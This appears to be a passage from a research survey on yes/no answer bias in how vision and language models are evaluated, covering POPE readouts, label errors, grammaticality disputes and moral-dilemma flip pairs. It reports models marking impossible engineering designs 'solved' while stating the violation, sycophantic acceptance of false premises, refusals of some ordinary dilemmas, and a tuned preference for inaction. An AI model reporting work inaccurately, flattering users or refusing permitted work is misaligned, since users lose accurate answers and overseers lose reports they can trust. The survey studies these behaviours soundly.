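Different evaluations of the same model can find different yes/no biases. In the adversarial setting, Li's team found that the original LLaVA answered yes 99.1% of the time, while *RelCheck* (2026) reports 86.0% and *Socratic Questioning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 61.3%. The three sets of scores imply specificities of about 2%, 26% and 62%. MiniGPT-4 leans toward yes in the 2023 paper, with a yes-rate of 66.7%, but toward no in *Socratic Questioning*, with a yes-rate of 36.3%.

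Differences in model version, prompt or question sample could explain part of this. Another possible cause is the readout, the rule that turns a model's output into a recorded yes or no. A language model writes in units called tokens, and it scores every token in its vocabulary before writing each one. An evaluator can look for "yes" or "no" in the finished text or compare the scores of certain yes and no tokens.

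*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) compares two rules of the second kind on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later version of LLaVA. The model's vocabulary has four tokens for "yes" and four for "no", because each word can appear with or without a capital letter and with or without the space before it. One rule compares the scores of only the lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space. The other compares the highest score among the four "yes" tokens with the highest among the four "no" tokens.

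Across 9,000 questions, the model never wrote either of the two tokens that the first rule compares. It always answered with a capitalised "Yes" or "No" token that included the preceding space. This is because the prompt ends with a label that opens the assistant's turn, so the answer comes in the middle of a line, where the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, attaches the preceding space to the word.

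| Adversarial setting | Two-token rule | Eight-token rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate | 76.0% | 45.2% |
| Recall | 95.9% | 78.3% |
| Specificity | 43.9% | 87.9% |
| Precision | 63.1% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 83.1% |
| F1 | 76.1% | 82.2% |

Both columns show the same answers from the same model. With the two-token rule, the model appears to have a strong yes-bias and to accept more than half of the absent objects as present. With the eight-token rule, which recovers what the model wrote, it leans slightly towards no and rejects 88% of the absent objects. Specificity doubles, while F1 rises by only six points.

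The two-token rule recorded every yes correctly but turned 924 of the model's 1,644 no answers into yes. Of these, 660 were correct rejections of absent objects. The other 264 were about objects that the labels list as present, so changing them to yes raised recall. The rule flipped 81% of the no answers about present objects and 50% of those about absent ones, which suggests that the two unused tokens still carry some information about what is in the image.

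Jayakumar and Thilak then tried LLaVA-1.5's token numbers on four other models to see whether only one model had the problem. The table gives F1 in the adversarial setting. For the third column, they looked up the yes and no tokens in each model's own vocabulary, and for the last column, they searched the generated text.

| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | Model's own tokens | Text search |
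|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.7% | 0% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7% | 0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 70.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The first two models use different vocabularies from LLaVA-1.5, so its token numbers stand for unrelated pieces of text in them. The borrowed rules therefore gave nearly the same answer to every question, yes with two tokens and no with eight. Searching the text failed on InstructBLIP because the decoded text didn't begin with the answer, and the search found a yes or no in the wrong place. An F1 very close to 66.7% on a balanced set is a good reason to check the readout before concluding anything about the model.

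It isn't known how many published results have this fault. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report improvements on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and none of them stated its readout. Their baseline F1 scores for the model ranged from 73.5% to 82.1% in the adversarial setting. Five of the six papers claimed improvements smaller than the 6.1-point difference made by the choice of readout. But Jayakumar and Thilak ran the main audit on a single model, compressed to 4-bit precision to fit on a laptop, so they decline to calculate corrected improvements or to say that any of the methods fails.

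The wording around the question can also shift a model's yes-rate with little effect on F1. On the first 500 adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered yes 54.6% of the time with one prompt format and 41.4% with its native format. Recall fell from 91.2% to 78.8%, while specificity, calculated from the counts, rose from 82% to 96%. F1 fell only from 87.2% to 86.2%, and accuracy rose from 86.6% to 87.4%.

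### Errors in the answer key

The original yes labels contain many more errors than the no labels. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 pictures and agree on whether each object was visible. Of the yes labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the no labels. Some pictures labelled as containing a motorcycle showed only a scooter, and some labelled as having no people had a person in the background or behind glass.

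These errors make a truthful model look biased towards no. A model that answered every clear question correctly would say yes to between 76.9% and 90.7% of the cases labelled positive and between 1.7% and 6.0% of those labelled negative, depending on how it treated the ambiguous questions. Its overall yes-rate would be between 39% and 48%, so a yes-rate of 45% on the original labels is not good evidence of a no-bias.

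The corrected test, RePOPE, reverses the labels that were wrong and drops the ambiguous questions. About 43% of the remaining cases are positive. On the original labels, 12 of the 17 models had a yes-rate below the 50% share of positive cases. On the corrected labels, 11 had a yes-rate above the 43% share. Six models switched from an apparent no-bias to an apparent yes-bias, though in each case one of the two biases was smaller than 1.5 percentage points.

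The ranking by F1 changed considerably as well:

| Model | F1 and rank, original labels | F1 and rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1%, 1st | 91.3%, 10th |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9%, 3rd | 94.2%, 1st |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8%, 11th | 88.2%, 17th |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7%, 12th | 94.1%, 2nd |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4%, 14th | 92.9%, 4th |

The models that rose most had said no to many absent objects that the labels listed as present, and the original test counted these answers as misses. Models that said yes more readily had received credit for agreeing with the labeling mistakes. In the random setting, the number of false positives nearly doubled for most models after the correction, because they had made the same mistakes as the annotators, such as accepting the scooter as a motorcycle.

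Ding and Zhang (2026) came across the same problem in *SpecLook*. Their system first answers with Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, and then decides whether to look more closely. On POPE, it accepted 3,899 confident answers for which the small model had proposed no region to zoom in on. Of the 234 that the original labels marked as wrong, 225 were "no" answers about objects labelled as present. Most of the 3,899 answers were "no", so most of the errors would be expected to be of this kind. But RePOPE reverses the label in 137 of the 234 cases and drops another 41 as ambiguous, which leaves fewer than a quarter as clear mistakes by the model.

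Some later papers use the corrected labels. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) applies them to the MSCOCO questions in a larger version of POPE that also draws on two other picture collections. Other papers still use the original labels, on which small differences between good models mean little.

### Scores and leans in 2025 and 2026

The newer results do not show near-constant yes answers. The 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested averaged between 87% and 91% accuracy on the original labels, with average yes-rates from 40% to 58%. Ding and Zhang report that Qwen3-VL-2B alone scored 92.1%, 89.1% and 87.6% in the random, popular and adversarial settings. Their full system, paired with a 7-billion-parameter model, reached 96.8%, 94.7% and 93.7% with the corrected labels.

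Several widely used models answer yes less than half of the time. Hu's team reported yes-rates of 42% to 44% for LLaVA-1.5, close to the 41% to 45% in the readout audit. *MHSA* (2026) reports 40.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the MSCOCO pictures. Label errors may explain part of that low rate, but the model's yes-rate was also low on similar questions about two other picture collections, at 39.6% and 35.4%.

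The method in *MHSA* adjusts the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input it draws on, and makes it say yes more often. The change was largest on pictures from ImageNet:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ImageNet pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate | 35.4% | 53.5% |
| Recall | 68.2% | 90.2% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| F1 | 79.9% | 87.1% |

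Accuracy did improve, but F1 rose by nearly twice as much. If the method had only removed the model's lean toward "no" and left accuracy at 82.8%, F1 would still have risen by about three points. The share of absent objects that the model says are present also rose, from 2.6% to 16.9%, which matters to anyone worried about hallucination.

Many comparisons omit the scores needed to see such a change. *TGIF* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists ten versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in its main POPE table, but gives only accuracy and F1. In the adversarial setting, the unmodified model has an accuracy of 79.0% and an F1 of 77.6%. If both scores come from the same answers, and half the questions were about objects that were present, its recall was about 73%, its specificity 85% and its yes-rate 44%. Its F1 is also almost five points lower than in the readout audit, although both papers name the same model.

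Two of the methods in that table, LayerCD and RepEdit-GA, have nearly equal accuracy in the adversarial setting, at 82.1% and 81.8%. RepEdit-GA has a higher F1, at 82.8% against 80.6%, but on the same assumption it accepts about 25% of absent objects, compared with about 10% for LayerCD.

That assumption fails for at least one row. The table lists a method called FarSight with an accuracy of 84.4% and an F1 of 78.5%. On a balanced set, a model with that accuracy can't have an F1 below 81.5%, even if all its errors are incorrect "no" answers. The two figures must come from different pools of answers or different ways of averaging, or else one of them is wrong.

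## Text-only tests: which models say yes too often, and which say no

Some language models answer yes too often on text questions, and others answer no too often. The direction of the bias depends on the model, the task, the length of the text and the wording of the question. Even models from one developer can have opposite biases on the same questions, and changing the prompt can reverse a single model's bias.

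### Opposite leans on the same strings

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can apply unfamiliar rules given in the prompt. Each question contains a grammar (a list of rules for building strings of symbols) and one string. The model may reason freely but must end with "Yes" if the rules can produce the string and "No" if they can't. The question set has 200 randomly generated grammars and strings of up to 50 symbols. Petty's team aimed for ten positive and ten negative cases of each length per grammar. Some grammars couldn't produce that many strings, so the analysis gives the two classes equal weight.

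Five of the eight models came from OpenAI. The two smallest, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, were much more accurate on positive cases than on negative ones. The larger GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o4-mini and o3 showed the reverse.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1% | 44.4% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 57.5% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% | 48.5% | No |
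| o4-mini | 59.2% | 58.1% | No |
| o3 | 70.4% | 70.1% | No |

GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1 have almost the same accuracy, but one says yes too often and the other says no too often. Macro-F1 can't show this difference. These scores also don't show how strongly each model leans toward yes or no, because Petty and colleagues averaged them over many small groups of strings.

Most of the models tended to reject short strings. As the strings got longer, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini answered yes more often, and at 50 symbols nearly all their answers were yes. GPT-4.1 answered no to most strings at every length. Accuracy also fell with length, and the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models shows them switching from working through the rules to guessing from surface features. The more a model guesses, the more its score on each class depends on which way it guesses.

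The negative cases were random sequences of symbols, which are fairly easy to reject. The team's software can also make harder ones by slightly altering valid strings, but the study didn't use them. A model that accepts random strings would probably accept at least as many of the altered ones.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

An earlier and more heated argument is about English grammar. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were correct, and each model judged every sentence ten times, for a total of 800 answers per model.

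The paper gives accuracy and the yes-rate, which are enough to calculate recall and specificity. For text-davinci-003, the yes-rate of 89.1% is 39.1 points above 50%. Adding those 39.1 points to the accuracy of 55.6% gives a recall of 94.7%, and subtracting them gives a specificity of 16.5%.

| Model | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% | 62.7% |
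| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% | 65.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 16.5% | 68.1% |

F1 ranks the three models in the opposite order to accuracy. The model with the highest F1 accepted five out of six ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues noted that the models with more correct answers on grammatical sentences had fewer on ungrammatical ones, and attributed the difference to a yes-bias.

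They also checked whether the ten repetitions would cancel out errors. Taking each model's more frequent answer to each sentence raised the overall yes-rate from 74.7% to 85.0%. Majority voting removes random variation, but if a model leans towards yes on most sentences, voting makes its share of yes answers even higher. The 80 human participants did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and much better on ungrammatical ones.

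Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the models and the people had done different tasks. The people pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models wrote free answers to a yes/no question. When Hu's team gave the models the C/N instructions, the yes-bias disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were then more accurate than the people. Text-davinci-003 lost its bias but stayed near chance, so the bias was not what had kept it from judging these sentences correctly when asked.

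Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marks sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the human participants accepted them. It also treats "themselves" for one person as an error, although some English speakers use it that way. As with the POPE labels, a doubtful key can make reasonable answers look like bias. But it can hardly explain why text-davinci-003 accepted 83.5% of the sentences marked as ungrammatical, because people did far better against the same key.

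The rest of the dispute is about the probabilities the models assign to sentences. Hu's team paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. The models nearly always gave the grammatical version a higher probability, except where one clause sat in the middle of another, a construction that people also had trouble judging. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, objected that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. They found that the single probability cut-off that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as the models' stated answers (59% and 56%).

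A single cut-off is a demanding test because a sentence can be improbable just for being long or containing rare words. Leivada and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that if models need a matched pair, they already differ from people. Neither result shows whether the models have a yes-bias, because a comparison between two sentences has no yes answer. The change of instructions is better evidence, and it suggests that much of the bias came from how the models were asked. Leivada's team disputes this, saying that the models often added irrelevant remarks or left out the letter. Hu's team could not code 4% of the answers from the two older models.

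Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, concluded that larger models do better but still don't match people. On the other side, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined how open-ended answers had been marked in this line of research and judged that 25% of the models' answers had been marked too harshly or incorrectly.

### A no-bias in checking answers, and a correction that overshot

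Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, found the opposite bias on reasoning questions. They turned ordinary questions into yes/no questions by adding a proposed answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" GPT-4 supplied the wrong answers for the negative cases. Most of the models they tested had higher precision than recall, a sign that they said "no" too often.

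The results are now mainly historical, but one row shows how much a correction for bias can hide. Mistral-7B checked answers to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K before and after fine-tuning designed to remove its no-bias. The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1. These scores imply that almost exactly half the answers were correct, so the formulas for balanced sets give the specificity and the yes-rate.

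| Mistral-7B on GSM8K | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.1% | 51.2% |
| Precision | 51.8% | 50.9% |
| Recall | 16.3% | 78.2% |
| Specificity (calculated) | 84% | 24% |
| Yes-rate (calculated) | 16% | 77% |
| F1 | 24.7% | 61.7% |

Tuning raised accuracy by only one point, leaving it close to chance, although Yu and colleagues take the higher F1 as a sign of better reasoning. The tuning replaced a large no-bias with a slightly smaller yes-bias, and the model went from accepting about one in six wrong answers to accepting three in four. Its new F1 is still below the 66.7% that a rule of always answering yes would score. Llama 3 8B changed similarly on these questions, with specificity falling from roughly 74% to 25% while accuracy rose by less than a point.

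The same tuning helped more on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Mistral's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.7% and its recall from 41.6% to 59.4%, while its specificity fell only from about 91% to 83%. A large part of its original errors on MuSiQue therefore came from a bias toward answering "no", which hid some of its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the arithmetic problems, it had little of that ability even after the bias was reduced.

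Even before tuning, Gemma-1.1-7B leaned toward yes on arithmetic and toward no on MuSiQue. On arithmetic, it accepted 83.7% of the correct answers, but its precision was only 54.6%, so it must have accepted most of the wrong ones too. On MuSiQue, its precision was 83.7% and its recall 52.9%, as expected from a model that says no too often.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any tuning, also switched Mistral from mostly answering no to mostly answering yes on arithmetic. Its recall rose to 76.3%, with a precision of 54.8%. On a balanced set, that implies a yes-rate of about 70%, compared with 16% without examples.

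### Impossible problems

A model can also say yes too readily by giving an answer to a problem that has no solution. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tests this with mathematics problems whose conditions contradict each other. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting accepted the false premise 36.03% of the time. The figure rises to 70.24% after excluding problems beyond the model's ability. *BrokenMath* contains 504 false theorems based on competition problems from 2025, and GPT-5 wrote proofs for some of them.

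Contradictory problems and false theorems are all negative cases, so a model that rejected every problem would get a perfect score on them. Failure rates on these cases can establish a yes-bias only alongside matching results on sound problems.

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 recent models engineering problems about steel beams under load and spinning disks. In half the problems, the load or speed exceeded the point at which the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, so one of the requested quantities had no valid value. The models had to return their results with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt included no warning that some designs were impossible.

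The table shows results for four of the models on the 76 main problems. A valid design counts as accepted if the model didn't flag it, even if the calculation contained errors. Accuracy and F1 are calculated from the counts.

| Model | Valid designs accepted | Impossible designs rejected | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 20 of 38 | 29 of 38 | 64.5% | 59.7% |
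| Claude Opus 5 | 38 of 38 | 10 of 38 | 63.2% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 of 38 | 5 of 38 | 56.6% | 69.7% |

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 accepted every valid design and most of the impossible ones. GPT-6-Luna rejected many more impossible designs, but it also rejected nearly half of the valid ones. Of these three models, it had the highest accuracy and the lowest F1. Opus 5.5 made no errors, so a model can do this task without favoring yes or no.

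Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 calculated the limits very precisely when asked for them separately, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the missed violations. Some loads exceeded the limit by only a fraction of a percent, which a model might reasonably attribute to rounding, but both models also accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond the point of collapse. In 27 of their 61 wrong acceptances, they stated the violation or printed a limit below the given load or speed, yet still reported the problem as solved.

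Yang and Wang also gave Opus 5 a new set of 40 valid and 40 impossible designs. When they asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, it rejected all the impossible designs and none of the valid ones. It had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for full answers. A yes/no test alone would have shown perfect specificity, even though the model accepts some impossible requests in ordinary use.

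Some of this research uses "sycophancy" to describe accepting a false premise, but the term also refers to giving way when a user objects to a correct answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a default readiness to believe statements from agreement with a user's stated preferences. In its tests, giving way under pressure lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points. Measuring that effect requires at least one objection from the user, whereas a yes-bias can appear in the first answer to a neutral question. A model without a yes-bias may still change a correct answer, whether yes or no, when a user insists.

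### True and false statements

Tests of factual claims also show bias in both directions. Some of the claim checkers described earlier accepted too many claims, and others rejected too many. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT and GLM models generally judged true claims from news reports correctly more often than false ones. Yu's MuSiQue questions, which also concern facts, mostly produced the opposite result.

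A forced yes or no can also hide that a model knows nothing about a statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) built nearly balanced sets of true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess. They argue that a model may have too little support for either a statement or its negation. If it must still answer yes or no, its answer will depend mostly on its general tendency to say one or the other.

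Models are often barely better than chance at the related task of judging whether a writer is honest. Researchers use the term truth-bias for the share of statements that a judge calls honest. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* cites rates of 67% to 99% for early models. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), four models also leaned towards "truthful" when given a simple prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning pushed small models towards "deceptive". Larger models leaned towards "truthful" under every prompt, with no notable gain in accuracy.

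Prompts based on different theories of lying produced an even wider range. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) compared seven theories across about 39,000 judgments. The share of statements judged honest was 32.2% with a theory that emphasises whether details can be checked, and 88.1% with a theory that people believe others by default. Accuracy varied much less, from 50.9% to 58.8%.

### The word "no" and the verdict it expresses

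Changing a question so that "no" expresses agreement can help show whether a model is biased toward a particular word or toward the judgment that word expresses. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tried this with five models on nine classification tasks, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other prompts were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

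In English, all five models chose the first option less often when they had to say yes to it. GPT-4o chose it for 62.7% of the items in the neutral form but said yes to only 36.8% in the direct form. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. He concluded that, in English, the models tend to choose the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

His counts support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Saying no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means choosing "Valid", the first option. But Braun compares the number of these answers with how often the model chose the second option in the neutral form, rather than the first. If GPT-4o had given the same verdicts as in the neutral form, it would have said no to the disagreement question 2,129 times. It said no 1,476 times, which is too few by this comparison.

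The agreement and disagreement questions also allow a check without the neutral form. For each item, the correct answer to exactly one of the two is yes, so together they make a balanced set.

| Model (English items) | First option, neutral form | Yes, direct question | Yes, agreement and disagreement combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.9% | 59.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 79.7% | 38.5% | 60.0% |
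| Gemma-2-27B | 88.0% | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 36.8% | 49.1% |

On the combined questions, four models have a yes-bias and GPT-4o has almost no bias. A general preference for the word "no" would have pushed all five below 50%. The English counts do show a shift towards the second option, whether choosing it meant answering "no" or, in the disagreement form, "yes", possibly because the models avoid endorsing the option named in the question. The shift may also come from the neutral form, which always listed the same option first and could have made models more likely to choose it.

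In *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found preferences for both yes and no in an older model, GPT-3.5. They asked whether statements about people's occupations were plausible or implausible, using fictional details so that the model had to rely on the reasoning in the prompt. About half of the correct answers were no. GPT-3.5 answered no to 95.0% of the questions when the examples and the question used words like "plausible", and to 4.6% when both used words like "implausible". In both cases it classified nearly all the statements as implausible, which looks like a no-bias with the first wording and a yes-bias with the second.

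When the examples used "plausible" and only the final question used "implausible", GPT-3.5 still said no 93.7% of the time. Because the question had changed, that answer now meant "plausible" instead of "implausible".

Newer models still have such preferences. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured separate biases towards a word, an answer position and a verdict in 23 configurations of frontier models, and found at least one in every configuration. A model with almost no preference for either word can still strongly favour one verdict, and reversing the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt won't reveal this.

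## What pushes a model towards yes or no

A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" has rejected a proposal, written the word "no" and chosen the option listed last. Its yes-rate can't show which of these influenced the answer. A fix for one may not help with the others. For example, listing "no" before "yes" can offset a preference for the last option, but it won't help with a model that tends to reject whatever it is asked about.

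### Measuring a lean without correct answers

Haonan Huang separates these influences in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and the redistribution of wealth. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families gave 1.35 million answers in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the model reasons before it answers. Some models refused two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

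The basic tool is a flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision with one feature reversed. For example, "Do you approve?" becomes "Do you oppose?" A model that favours the greater-good course should say yes to the approval question and no to the opposition question. Let p₊ be how often it says yes to approval, and p₋ how often it says no to opposition. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

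z measures which course the model favours, and b measures its lean towards yes or no. Suppose a model answers yes to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and yes to "Do you oppose?" 20% of the time. It then answers no to the second question 80% of the time, so p₊ = 0.30 and p₋ = 0.80. This makes z 0.10, a slight preference for the greater-good course, and b −0.50, a strong lean towards no. A model with the same preference and no lean would answer yes to the approval question 55% of the time and yes to the opposition question 45% of the time.

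A flip pair works as a small balanced set, like Braun's agreement and disagreement questions, and b is recall minus specificity. The model in the example has a b of −0.50, which means a yes-rate of 25%. If the greater-good course were correct, the model's recall would be 30% and its specificity 80%. If the rule-keeping course were correct, they would be 20% and 70%, which gives the same difference of −50 points.

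Accuracy, by contrast, would be 55% in one case and 45% in the other. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so Huang's results measure how far a model leans towards one answer, not how often it is wrong.

### Two models with different leans

Huang asked the approval and opposition questions with the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes", to separate the effect of the word from that of its position. Changing the order reverses a pull towards a position but not a pull towards a word. Half the sum of the values of b from the two orders therefore gives the effect of the word, and half their difference gives the effect of position.

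Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a b of −0.91 (a yes-rate of about 5%) when "yes" came first and about −0.48 (a yes-rate of about 26%) when "no" came first. Half the sum of these b values is −0.70, a pull towards the word "no". Half their difference is −0.21, a pull towards the last option.

The word "yes" still always expresses the affirmative verdict in this design. Huang therefore added eight questions that the models answered with letters. These covered every combination of approval or opposition, A or B as the letter for yes, and the order of the options. If a model still gives the affirmative answer more than half the time across all eight, neither the letter nor its position can explain the preference, which Huang calls "verdict attachment".

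| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total lean (b) with "yes" first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Pull towards the letter A | −0.40 | −0.12 |

When the models answered with letters instead of yes or no, Sonnet 4.5 gave the affirmative verdict 52% of the time and GPT-5.6-Luna 71%. Sonnet no longer showed its strong no-bias, but it now favoured the letter B. Luna had looked almost neutral on the yes/no questions, but with letters it often affirmed both approval and opposition. The result held with four other sets of labels and at all three levels of reasoning, with values from +0.16 to +0.42.

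An evaluator who only swapped "approve" for "oppose" in the question would flag Sonnet 4.5 and pass Luna. Because "yes" affirms both versions of the question, the bias this test attributes to the word also includes any pull towards the affirmative verdict. If the two pulls simply add up, Luna's pull towards the word "yes" must be about −0.45, an aversion that cancels its pull towards the affirmative verdict. Alternatively, Luna may lean towards affirming only when it answers in letters. The yes/no results fit both explanations.

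### How far the measurements can be trusted

Luna's verdict attachment depends heavily on the wording. Huang repeated the test, replacing the single-word change from "approve" to "oppose" with two fully worded questions for each dilemma, one proposing each course of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its total lean on the yes/no questions went from −0.08 to −0.35, so it said yes only about a third of the time. An ordinary flipped-question test would have caught this bias towards no. Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards no with both wordings.

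A person who is neutral about a proposal might also honestly say no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Three of Huang's results suggest that neutrality isn't the main reason models do this. When models stated their decision in their own words, 97.5% of responses committed to one course of action. Sonnet 4.5 stopped rejecting both questions when it answered in letters, though a neutral respondent would still have had reason to reject both. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas but showed almost no bias towards "yes" or "no".

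The precision of the estimates depends far more on the number of dilemmas, 18, than on the number of answers, because asking about the same dilemma thousands of times doesn't show how a model would treat a new one. For Sonnet 4.5, only 43% of the planned sets of matching yes/no answers were complete. Of the 23 configurations, 20 still had a measurable lean after correction for multiple comparisons and with very small effects left out.

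How undecided a model is also affects how much of its lean is visible. Huang had each model rate both courses on graded scales and used the difference as its stance, θ, which runs from −1 to +1. The chance of choosing the greater-good course in each half of a flip pair is then modelled as

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The push towards yes or no is m, and s describes how gradually the answers change as the stance changes.

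Suppose m is −0.25 and s is 0.25. On a dilemma where the model leans towards neither course (θ = 0), p₊ is 27% and p₋ is 73%, so b is −0.46. On one where it leans clearly towards the greater-good course (θ = 0.75), p₊ is 88% and p₋ is 98%, so b is only −0.10. The same push changes the answer less often when the model already leans clearly one way.

A test with many clear-cut questions can therefore make a strongly biased model look neutral. Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no bias towards yes or no overall, but only three of its 18 dilemmas were close calls. Similarly, on the picture questions in POPE, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO showed almost no yes-bias until the absent objects were ones that could plausibly have been in the picture.

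### Models that say no to both versions of a question

Huang's work analyses a finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this bias says no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also says no when asked whether to stay on the call.

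Asking both versions was necessary because "no" often means doing nothing. The models also strongly preferred inaction, more than people did, and a single question about whether to act could not have separated this preference from the no-bias. The team found the no-bias again in everyday dilemmas adapted from the forum Reddit. Human participants' answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two versions, according to 404 Media, while the bias of the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

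Huang used dilemmas from the same study and tested models on question pairs in its style, with the options in both orders. The table shows how often three newer models answered a pair consistently, with yes to one question and no to the other.

| Model, without reasoning | Consistent with "yes or no" | Consistent with "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 21% |
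| GPT-5.6-Luna | 54% | 52% |

Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" in the instruction removed most of Haiku's inconsistency, some of Sonnet's and none of Luna's. With "yes or no", whenever Haiku or Sonnet was inconsistent, it answered "no" to both questions. An evaluator who used only that order could easily have concluded that both models tend to reject moral proposals, but the order of the options explains much of Haiku's result. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards yes on the approval and opposition questions, so the no-bias isn't universal among newer models.

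### Saying no when knowledge is missing

Questions with correct answers can be used to test whether a model's lean towards yes or no depends on its knowledge. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) tested four models on seven sets of factual questions. They asked each question in a yes/no form and as a choice between two statements, one equivalent to yes and the other to no. If a model's knowledge supports the negative answer, the model should choose it in both forms.

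The negative bias score takes specificity minus recall in the yes/no form, subtracts the same gap in the other form, and halves the result. On a balanced set, this equals how much the yes/no form lowers the yes-rate. A model that picks the affirmative statement 50% of the time but says yes only 40% of the time scores 0.10.

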